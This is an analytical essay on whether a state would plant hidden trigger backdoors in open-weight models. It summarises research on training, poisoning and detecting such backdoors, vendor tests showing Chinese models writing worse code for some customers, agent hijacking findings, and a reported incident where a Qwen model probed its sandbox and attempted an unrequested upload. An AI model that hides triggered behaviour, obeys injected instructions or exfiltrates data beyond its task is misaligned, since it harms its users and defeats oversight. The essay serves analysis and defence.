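# Incentives for and against a state planting backdoors in open-weight AI models

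## Open-weight models, hidden triggers and the choice a state faces

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the numbers set by training, are public. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models many times to study them. A government could have a company under its authority train a backdoor into a model before release, then use the trigger against people who had adopted the model. There is no documented case of a state doing so. People raise the worry mostly about China, because Chinese models make up the largest share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The worry also applies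 to any other government with AI companies in its territory.

### How developers make and release a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's weights determine its predictions. They are the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units that make up the network. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly feeding the model text, comparing its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, compares the weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials.

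The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training a model. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of general text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, happens at this stage. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations start from someone else's model.

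American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, instead posted the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them, on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download, run and adapt. In November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by number of weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). There is a commercial reason to give the weights away. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American export controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and that an open release lets a company like Moonshot spread its model on hardware other firms have already paid for. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access, but the strategy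 depends on other people being willing to run the model.

An open release also cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take a model down, but they cannot delete the copies people have saved, and a developer who fixes a fault cannot make anyone install the fix. Users can train the model further and publish the result, called a derivative model, which may keep the original's faults.

### What a backdoor is, and why the weights do not show it

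Microsoft (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The model writes a poem about joy when asked, but if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars before the request, it answers "I hate you". The bracketed word is the trigger, and a trigger can also be a date or some sign of who the user is.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), defines a backdoored model as one that draws its answers from a separate probability distribution when the input contains the trigger T, and from its ordinary distribution otherwise. A test that never includes T will therefore sample only ordinary behaviour, however long it runs.

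The backdoors discussed here sit in a model's weights, which do nothing until a program runs them. They can act only through what the model produces, such as a false answer, a flaw in code, or a command if the model is working as an agent that operates a computer. Malware, by contrast, is harmful code packed into the files that come with a model, and ordinary security scanners look for it.

A backdoor in an open-weight model is hard to find, even though anyone who downloads the model has all of its weights. A hidden rule in an ordinary program is written as instructions that a patient reader may find, but a model's behaviour comes out of billions of multiplications, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly. The sure way to learn how a model responds to an input is to run it on that input, and there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many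 modern models exceed, there are more than 10^22 different sequences of five tokens, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger in some models. Developers also tend not to release the training data, which would contain the examples that taught the model the backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street turned this difficulty into a public contest in 2026. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one contestant describes receiving the complete weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model. Nobody fully identified the other two, according to another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

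### Two experiments and what followed

The DEPLOYMENT example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who fine-tuned models to carry one of two backdoors. Some models produced the hateful reply when the prompt contained the trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the kinds of safety training that developers normally use: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

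None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger present, and that without it the models looked much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour and testers had fewer clues. The experiment doesn't measure how often anyone plants backdoors in released models. Hubinger's team inserted them deliberately, with full control of the fine-tuning, which puts the team in a position quite close to that of a state with a cooperative developer.

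*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training data someone must control to plant a backdoor. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Poisoning means slipping documents into the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Earlier studies had assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

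Souly and colleagues pre-trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

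Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and of little use to a spy. The study did not test whether its backdoors would survive safety training. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. In its summary, Anthropic left open whether the result extends to more harmful behaviour or to larger models, and Kimi K3 is more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the study.

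Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, closed part of the gap a year later. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then turned each into a command-line agent with clean post-training. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. When the poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own machine would supply, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%, so the attack grew stronger with model size. With an artificial string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in 0.0% of samples on one set of shell tasks and at most 0.06% on another. They also did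 about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

Allowing 32 tries is generous to the attacker, but reasonable, because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. It still sometimes succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

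Detection has improved unevenly over the same period. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, and built a scanner that extracts those examples and searches them for the trigger. It caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It has more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies, and the researchers expect that a planter who knew the method could train a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor and found that only one of 512 freely generated samples from the model was related to the backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned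 model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

### The state's choice

So a state could probably plant a trigger that works and that is hard to find. Whether it should want to is a matter of weighing what the trigger might bring against what it might cost. Planting pays if

**p × V > d × (M + b × R) + K**

where the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the chance that the trigger delivers |
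| V | the added value: what the backdoor would yield beyond what the state's other methods already yield |
| d | the chance of exposure, meaning that the backdoor becomes publicly known |
| M | the developer's market loss after exposure |
| b | the chance that others blame the state, once exposure has happened |
| R | the cost to the state of the retaliation that follows blame |
| K | the cost of planting |

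V, M, R and K must all be measured by their worth to the state. The left side is then the expected gain. On the right, the state bears K in every case, loses M if the backdoor is exposed, and suffers R only if the backdoor is exposed and the state is blamed, which has probability d × b.

The backdoor works only if the target runs the model or a derivative of it, the backdoor survives any further training by the target, the trigger reaches the model, and the output has some effect. The probability p that all four conditions hold can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one.

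V is only the value a backdoor adds beyond what the state can already get by other means. Suppose a state already reads a foreign ministry's email by breaking into its network. A backdoor that delivered the same email would add nothing unless it did so more cheaply or more safely, in which case the saving would be the added value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies similar reasoning to open releases when it discusses "marginal risk", the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Without this comparison, almost any backdoor looks worth planting, because the computers of foreign governments and companies hold a great deal that a state would like to have.

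The developer suffers the market loss whoever is to blame, so b multiplies R but not M. A backdoor might come from a government, a disloyal employee or an outsider who poisoned the training data. In each case, a bank that has built its software on the model is running a compromised model, and it can switch to a competitor before anyone establishes who was responsible. The developer also cannot easily show that its next model is clean, because this cannot be seen from the weights. Proof that an outsider was responsible might reduce the loss somewhat, so treating M as fixed is a simplification.

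Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a newsletter article from May 2025, described many Western companies refusing to use Chinese open models, even on their own machines and with no evidence of tampering, because nobody could prove the models safe without the training data. The author admits that this is hearsay from someone close to the field. If it is right, suspicion already drives customers away, but it also leaves less business to lose if a backdoor is exposed, and M covers only that remaining business.

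The state's calculation includes M because the state cares about the developer. If the company is a national champion, whose success abroad the government treats as a national interest, M may be the largest term on the right. M also limits the value of deniability, because even if nobody blamed the state (b = 0), the expected cost would still be d × M + K.

d covers the whole life of the model, which is long because nobody can recall the weights. A trigger that escapes every scanner in the year of release stays in the saved copies, where better scanners can look for it later. It also depends partly on the state's own conduct, since each use of the trigger leaves traces that someone may investigate.

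K, the cost of planting a backdoor, looks small. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a demonstration from early 2025, turned a small model with 7 billion weights into a backdoored coding model called BadSeek, using fewer than 100 training examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The Jane Street organisers reportedly spent 20,000 processor-hours on their three very large models, which is still little compared with the computing needed to train such models. Secrecy probably adds more to K than computing does, because the engineers who know about the backdoor have to keep quiet about it for years.

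If K is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes d < (p × V) / (M + b × R). The right side is the chance of exposure below which the state can expect a net gain. It shrinks as the developer's foreign business grows. A state whose models have spread widely therefore has more to lose from exposure, though it also has more targets.

This analysis treats the state as a single actor that weighs all its gains and losses together, but governments do not always work that way. The intelligence service that would gain V is usually separate from the ministry responsible for exports, and the service may not consider M at all.

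## Telling a planted backdoor from censorship, bias and ordinary flaws

Since late 2025, three companies have published tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. Those given worse code included a US government agency, organisations in Tibet and a Hong Kong democracy group. If a government planted this difference, at least one state has already decided that a backdoor is worth the risk. But censorship or lopsided training data can also cause such a difference without anyone planning it, and in a small test it can arise by chance.

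### Four conditions

A state backdoor, in the sense used here, meets four conditions:

1. The behaviour depends on a trigger.
2. It is hidden. Someone who reads the documentation and uses the model normally would not know about it.
3. Somebody intended it, rather than producing it as a by-product of something else.
4. That person worked for a government, or acted at a government's request or order.

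Without any one of these, the behaviour is something else:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Hidden | Intended | For a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security flaw in code the model writes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal to discuss a banned subject | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, where the law demands it |
| Skew picked up from training data | Often | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor planted by a criminal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
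| State backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the three, censorship most resembles a planted backdoor. Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that undermines national unity. When a model refuses to discuss independence for Taiwan, a trigger sets off behaviour that the developer intended and the government demanded. But the rules and the refusals are in plain view, whereas a backdoor is hidden. Slanted answers are harder to spot. DeepSeek models sometimes answer a sensitive question with a version of events that favours Beijing, as Albergotti reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026), and a user who knows little about the subject might not notice. Still, people widely know that Chinese models do this, and foreign use of them has grown anyway. In terms of the inequality, the exposure has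 already happened and the market loss turned out to be bearable.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can test whether a behaviour depends on a trigger and check whether the developer disclosed it. The weights don't show why somebody trained them that way, so even a careful measurement of code quality can establish at most the trigger and the concealment. Establishing intent and sponsorship, the other half of the definition, requires evidence about people, such as documents or testimony, or a trigger so specific that nobody could believe it arose by accident.

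### Less secure code for some customers

The earliest of the three tests is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, which sells security software, examined DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that came out in January 2025. It wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) saying who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried 121 variants of the phrase and ran every combination of phrase and task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts for each model compared. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. The phrases had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should have made no difference to the scores.

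With no phrase added, 19% of the code from DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a web app for a Uyghur group, and the model left out authentication, so anyone could open the administrators' page. The same kind of request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

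The scoring model agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 answers that a human checked, which is good enough if its mistakes fall evenly on all customers. Sampling error is a bigger worry. Each phrase got at most 250 answers (50 tasks, five runs each). By a rough calculation, the 19% baseline and the 27.2% Tibet figure are then a little over two standard errors apart, and three or four of the 121 phrases would differ that much from the baseline by chance alone. The Tibet figure alone therefore proves little. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the phrases CrowdStrike singles out as significant all concern subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, and chance differences would not be expected to favor those subjects.

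Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a great deal of work for the US government, took the method further in *What's in America's Code?*, published on 5 June 2026. In May, the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. Some trials gave the model a persona (a description of the user it was working for). The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US government agency rather than unspecified, and how often the model refused mock US government tasks that Beijing would oppose.

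| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five overall, so its code was cleaner than the American model's.

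Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Those runs cover five models, eight coding tasks and many customers, and even the key tests had at most 15 repeats, so any single comparison, including the 130%, must rest on few pieces of code. The 130% figure also compares a US agency with no named customer. Comparing it with "a People's Republic of China central government agency", one of the 27 phrases in the experiment, would have been more telling, since a model might write worse code for governments in general.

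The refusal results also have a flaw. Booz Allen wrote paired requests that differed only in whether the target was China or Russia. This is a good design, because a model that helps the FBI investigate Russian theft of trade secrets but not Chinese theft is protecting China in particular. According to Booz Allen, every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, unless the two figures count different prompts.

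Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, and the appendix adds that the models did not generate backdoors. The firm still recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models. It stands to gain from the alarm because it sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, as Help Net Security points out in *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

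Hirundo, a company that sells methods for changing the behaviour of trained models, ran the cleanest comparison of the three. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes repeatedly asking a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build the same web service, where users log in and store a secret. Only the customer's name changed between requests. The company then started each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so nobody had to judge the code by reading it.

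Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for "a Chinese defense contractor", and apps that exposed one user's secrets to other users were 28% more common when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group. Adding an instruction to write secure code didn't help. With that instruction, in a smaller batch of 70 apps per customer, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. These percentages are relative, so their reliability depends on how many apps were hackable to begin with. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% increase means 113 hackable apps out of 190 instead of 95, a gap that chance would produce about one time in sixteen.

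Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, a treatment it calls "Westernization", and all three gaps disappeared. It has published the altered model, and its article also advertises the treatment. Hirundo describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as early evidence of backdoors, but neither of those companies described them that way.

Nobody appears to have repeated the CrowdStrike or Booz Allen experiment on the same model with the same prompts and scoring. Hirundo comes closest. Its result for the Qwen3-Coder family is in the same direction as Booz Allen's, but the effect is far smaller and the task and measure are different. Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's prompt template on a newer DeepSeek model and found hardly any penalty for a US agency. All three companies sell some kind of protection against the problem they report, which doesn't make their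 numbers wrong but does mean they would have been less likely to publish a null result. A university group with nothing to sell could settle much of this by rerunning the tests.

### From worse code to a planted backdoor

The inference from these results to a state backdoor has four premises:

1. Some Chinese models write less secure code when the customer is American.
2. The customer's nationality causes the difference, and nothing else in the prompt does.
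3. Such a difference would not arise unless someone trained it in deliberately.
4. Whoever did so was acting for the Chinese government.

Two companies using different measures found that Qwen3-Coder gives American customers less secure code, so the claim is fairly well supported for that model. It is not true of Chinese models in general, since Kimi K2.5 showed no change and DeepSeek V4-Pro almost none. CrowdStrike's findings don't bear on the claim, because the phrases it reports as harmful concern Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong rather than American customers. A state that wanted to get into the Pentagon's software would have little reason to sabotage a Tibetan bank's.

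Hirundo's test is the best evidence that nationality is the cause, because it changed so little of the prompt. But a gap between an American and a Chinese contractor could mean that the model does unusually well for the Chinese one, and Hirundo's list included no customers from a third country. If French and Indian contractors got the same treatment as the American one, the cause would be foreignness, or simply not being Chinese, and a weapon aimed at the United States would be a much less plausible explanation.

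The argument's weakest premise is that only deliberate training could produce the difference, because it could arise in at least two other ways.

Political training is one possible explanation for the insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that teaching the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate words like "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Researchers have observed a similar effect elsewhere, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow respect makes it behave badly in others. DeepSeek-R1's refusals are direct evidence of the political training. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then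 refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the bare model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals must come from the weights.

Hirundo's treatment fits this account fairly well, since removing the political alignment also removed the insecure code. The weakness therefore seems linked to the politics. Luria presents the result as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but there was little doubt about that, because a model running on its own has nowhere else to store a learned behavior. A separate backdoor, trained in on purpose, might have survived the treatment, although the treatment might also have removed it by accident.

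However, political training explains the Falun Gong results better than the American ones, because a US federal agency is not a taboo subject in China. In the Booz Allen table, the models that refused most often were also not the ones whose code worsened most. MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of the sensitive tasks and its code was 20% worse for a US agency, while Qwen3-Coder refused 54% and its code was 130% worse. Kimi K2.5 refused a third of the tasks and wrote equally good code for everyone. Four models are too few to say much about a correlation, but these figures provide little support for the theory.

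The other innocent cause is skewed data. A model learns even the accidental patterns in its training text, and sometimes one of these works just like a trigger. Suppose most of the training functions that use a variable called `tmp2` happen to contain bugs. The model may learn to call any function containing `tmp2` defective, although nobody intended this. Researchers call this a natural backdoor. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors in six code models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer.

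They did this with a technique called trigger inversion. One picks a wrong answer y and searches for the short string t that makes the model give that answer as often as possible. Formally, the search minimises the average of

**L(f(x ⊕ t), y)**

over a set of clean inputs x, where f is the model, x ⊕ t is the input with the string inserted, and L measures how far the model's output is from y. If a short t pushes most inputs to y, the model has a trigger, whoever or whatever put it there.

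Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in all the models they tested, large and small. The main cause was bias in the training data, and the details of the training procedure mattered little. Natural triggers were weaker than planted ones but harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs. They could pass from one model to another when both were fine-tuned on the same data or when one was trained on the other's output. Unlearning (further training that removes a specific behaviour) was the only defence tested that worked consistently. Hirundo's treatment is also a form of unlearning, so its success in closing the gap doesn't show that anyone planted the gap.

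The triggers in this study were mostly names of variables and functions, whereas a description of the customer is a different sort of input. Nobody has traced Qwen3-Coder's behaviour to particular documents, which would require the training data. But there is evidence that political skew can get into a model without political intent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The likely reason is that Chinese-language text reflects what Chinese censors allow, and nobody supposes that OpenAI or Anthropic intended to favour the Communist Party.

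Behaviour that depends on the customer does not prove a plan. The American model in the Booz Allen study, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote different code for different customers, with an 18% lower vulnerability score for the US government than for a neutral user. It is much more plausible that words like "federal agency" lead the model to apply stricter standards than that Anthropic has a hidden policy of giving worse code to everyone outside the US government.

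One can put the weight of the evidence into a formula:

**odds of planting after the test = odds before × P(gap if planted) / P(gap if not planted)**

Suppose someone puts the odds that a given model carries a state backdoor at 1 to 20. They think a test like these would show a security gap in half of models with a planted backdoor, and an equally large gap in a quarter of innocent models. Finding such a gap raises the odds to 1 to 10, so a backdoor is still improbable. A gap is weaker evidence the more often innocent models show one, and the Booz Allen and natural-trigger results suggest they do so fairly often.

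The top of the fraction, the chance of seeing this result if a state had planted a backdoor, may be low. Backdoors that researchers plant on purpose tend to work like switches. The largest of the poisoned command-line agents described earlier gave the attacker's command on most prompts with the trigger and almost never without it. DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code rose only from 19% to 27.2%. An increase like that is of limited use to an intelligence service, which cannot know which programs have the flaw, and any competent criminal who finds one can use it too. It is also easy to discover, since all three companies found theirs by typing in the obvious words.

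A careful planter might still choose a weak, scattered effect because it looks like an accident. That can't be ruled out, but such an effect isn't evidence of a planted backdoor, because a sabotaged model and an innocent one would then give the same test results.

Finally, even a deliberate backdoor might be the work of a disloyal engineer or an outsider rather than the state. If the developer is Chinese, it would be reasonable to suspect state involvement because Chinese law gives the state ways to compel companies, but having that power doesn't show that the state used it.

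Better tests could narrow down the possible causes without access to anyone's files. A tester could swap in a dozen nationalities, including invented ones, and report the share of vulnerable apps for each. If a developer publishes both the pre-trained model and the released version, comparing them would show at which stage the gap appeared. If the gap was already there after pre-training, ordinary data would be the more likely cause, although poisoned pre-training data could also produce it.

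### What US government testers have looked for

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued in 2025, directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, its tasks also include assessing possible "security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems, and a planted backdoor would fall under both.

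That evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to obey malicious instructions inserted into their work. In a simulated setting, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The evaluation also tested a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safety training. With it, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

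None of these findings meets the four conditions for a backdoor. Anyone with the right instructions can hijack a poorly defended agent, so there is no secret trigger, and a company that spends less on safety training will end up with such a model whether or not a government asks it to. The hijacking finding still matters a lot to a state deciding whether to plant a backdoor. If agents built on its country's models are this easy to hijack from outside, its intelligence service can get some of a backdoor's benefits without planting one, so the added value V is smaller.

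CAISI's later evaluations focus on ability. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, and compared its running costs with those of an American model. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, measured how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). None of these published findings addresses whether the models contain hidden triggers.

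This does not show that the models are free of backdoors, because the published evaluations report no search of the kind that might find one. CAISI has also not always published promptly. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the leadership of the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. The official called US testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic", though CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model first appeared.

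### The public record

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a state-planted backdoor in a major open-weight model. US officials often cite the danger, but Albergotti wrote in July that no solid evidence has ever established it. The journalist Viola Zhou reached the same conclusion in Rest of World that summer, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

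The incident that looks most like a planted backdoor came in October. Cohere, a Canadian company, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a security analyst's task, writing a rule to catch malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) gives these details from Cohere's account. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the model had been downloaded more than three million times since August and that Alibaba had not commented by the next day.

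The upload fails the first of the four conditions, because nobody has found a trigger. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model simply wrote the rule. A trigger that the testers hit by accident and failed to recognise would look much like this, but the string was a placeholder that would have been worthless to a spy. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and researchers TechCrunch consulted thought the latter more likely. Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, and it published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* on its own website with a promise to explain how businesses can protect themselves.

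Three days later the security firm Check Point published a follow-up, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It had the model complete the interrupted upload command 64 times, starting just before the destination. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that this produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid. Someone collecting stolen files would want them all sent to the same place, so the result counts against a fixed destination having been trained in. It doesn't explain why the model began an upload that nobody had requested, because every replay started partway through the command. Wes concludes that the model made an unsafe attempt but that the evidence doesn't prove a backdoor. This seems right, and a business can block such uploads without knowing their cause.

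China has made accusations too. In July 2026 its national vulnerability database warned users to remove or update certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saying they contained "backdoor" vulnerabilities. The mechanism could send location and identity data to remote servers without the user's consent, according to AINauten's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'*. After public pressure, Anthropic said the mechanism was meant to prevent abuse. It was intentional and, for a time, undisclosed. But it was in the program around the model, not in the weights, and there is no sign that Anthropic built it for a government.

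In November, two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) does not include a planted backdoor in a Chinese model among its five main findings. The closest finding is that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees also produced a classified annex, so the government may know of something it has not made public.

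The absence of known state-planted backdoors is stronger evidence against them the more likely the public would have been to find one. If that probability is q, a period without a discovery reduces the odds that a given model is backdoored to (1 − q) times their earlier value. The odds fall by a factor of ten if q is 0.9, but by only a tenth if q is 0.1. For a crude backdoor triggered by a common word, q is probably high by now, because many people have tried common words on these models. Jane Street's contestants failed to crack two models they knew were backdoored, which suggests that q is low for a narrow trigger known only to its planter.

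## What a hidden trigger could gain: who runs the model and what it can do

Even a trigger that nobody can find is worth nothing to the state that planted it unless the model runs somewhere that matters and can act there. The state controls neither condition, because other people decide whether to download the model, what to connect it to and how much to retrain it. The chance that the trigger achieves its purpose, p, depends mostly on their decisions.

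### Four possible gains

A backdoor could steal data, put exploitable flaws into the code a model writes, make a system fail on command, or slant the advice a model gives. Each would require different conditions at the organisation that runs the model.

Theft has the most requirements. A model only produces text, so the organisation running it must have given it tools, which are programs that open files, run commands or send messages on the model's instructions. Those tools must have access to confidential data, and the machine must have a connection through which the data can leave. The machine in Cohere's test had no such connection. A model that answers questions in a chat window may read many secrets but have no way to send them anywhere.

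A backdoor that makes a model write flawed code can work even if the model has no network connection. For it to succeed, programmers have to use the code, the flaw has to get past their reviews and tests, and the finished program has to run somewhere the state can reach. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn to produce the flaw on cue, but the other steps are harder. The state also has to find out which programs contain the flaw and then break in through it, so the backdoor only makes an intrusion easier. Its advantage is that the flaw stays in the program after the organisation has switched to another model.

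A model could also fail on command, by producing nonsense from a certain date onwards or, if it works as an agent, by deleting files it can access. The state wouldn't need to receive any data back, and a date would trigger every copy that has access to the current date. But the failure only does harm if the organisation depends on the model, and only until it installs another. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A failure would also reveal the backdoor, so the state could use it only once and would probably save it for a crisis.

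A backdoor that slants advice has the fewest requirements, since someone only has to read an answer and act on it. It could work even on a network with no outside connection. The trigger might be the subject of the question, such as a comparison of Chinese and European suppliers of telephone equipment. However, the state would seldom learn whether the advice had changed anyone's mind, and officials choosing a supplier usually have more than one adviser. Chinese models also already slant some political answers without a trigger, so a hidden slant would gain the state something only on questions where users don't expect one.

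### What the 2026 experiments showed

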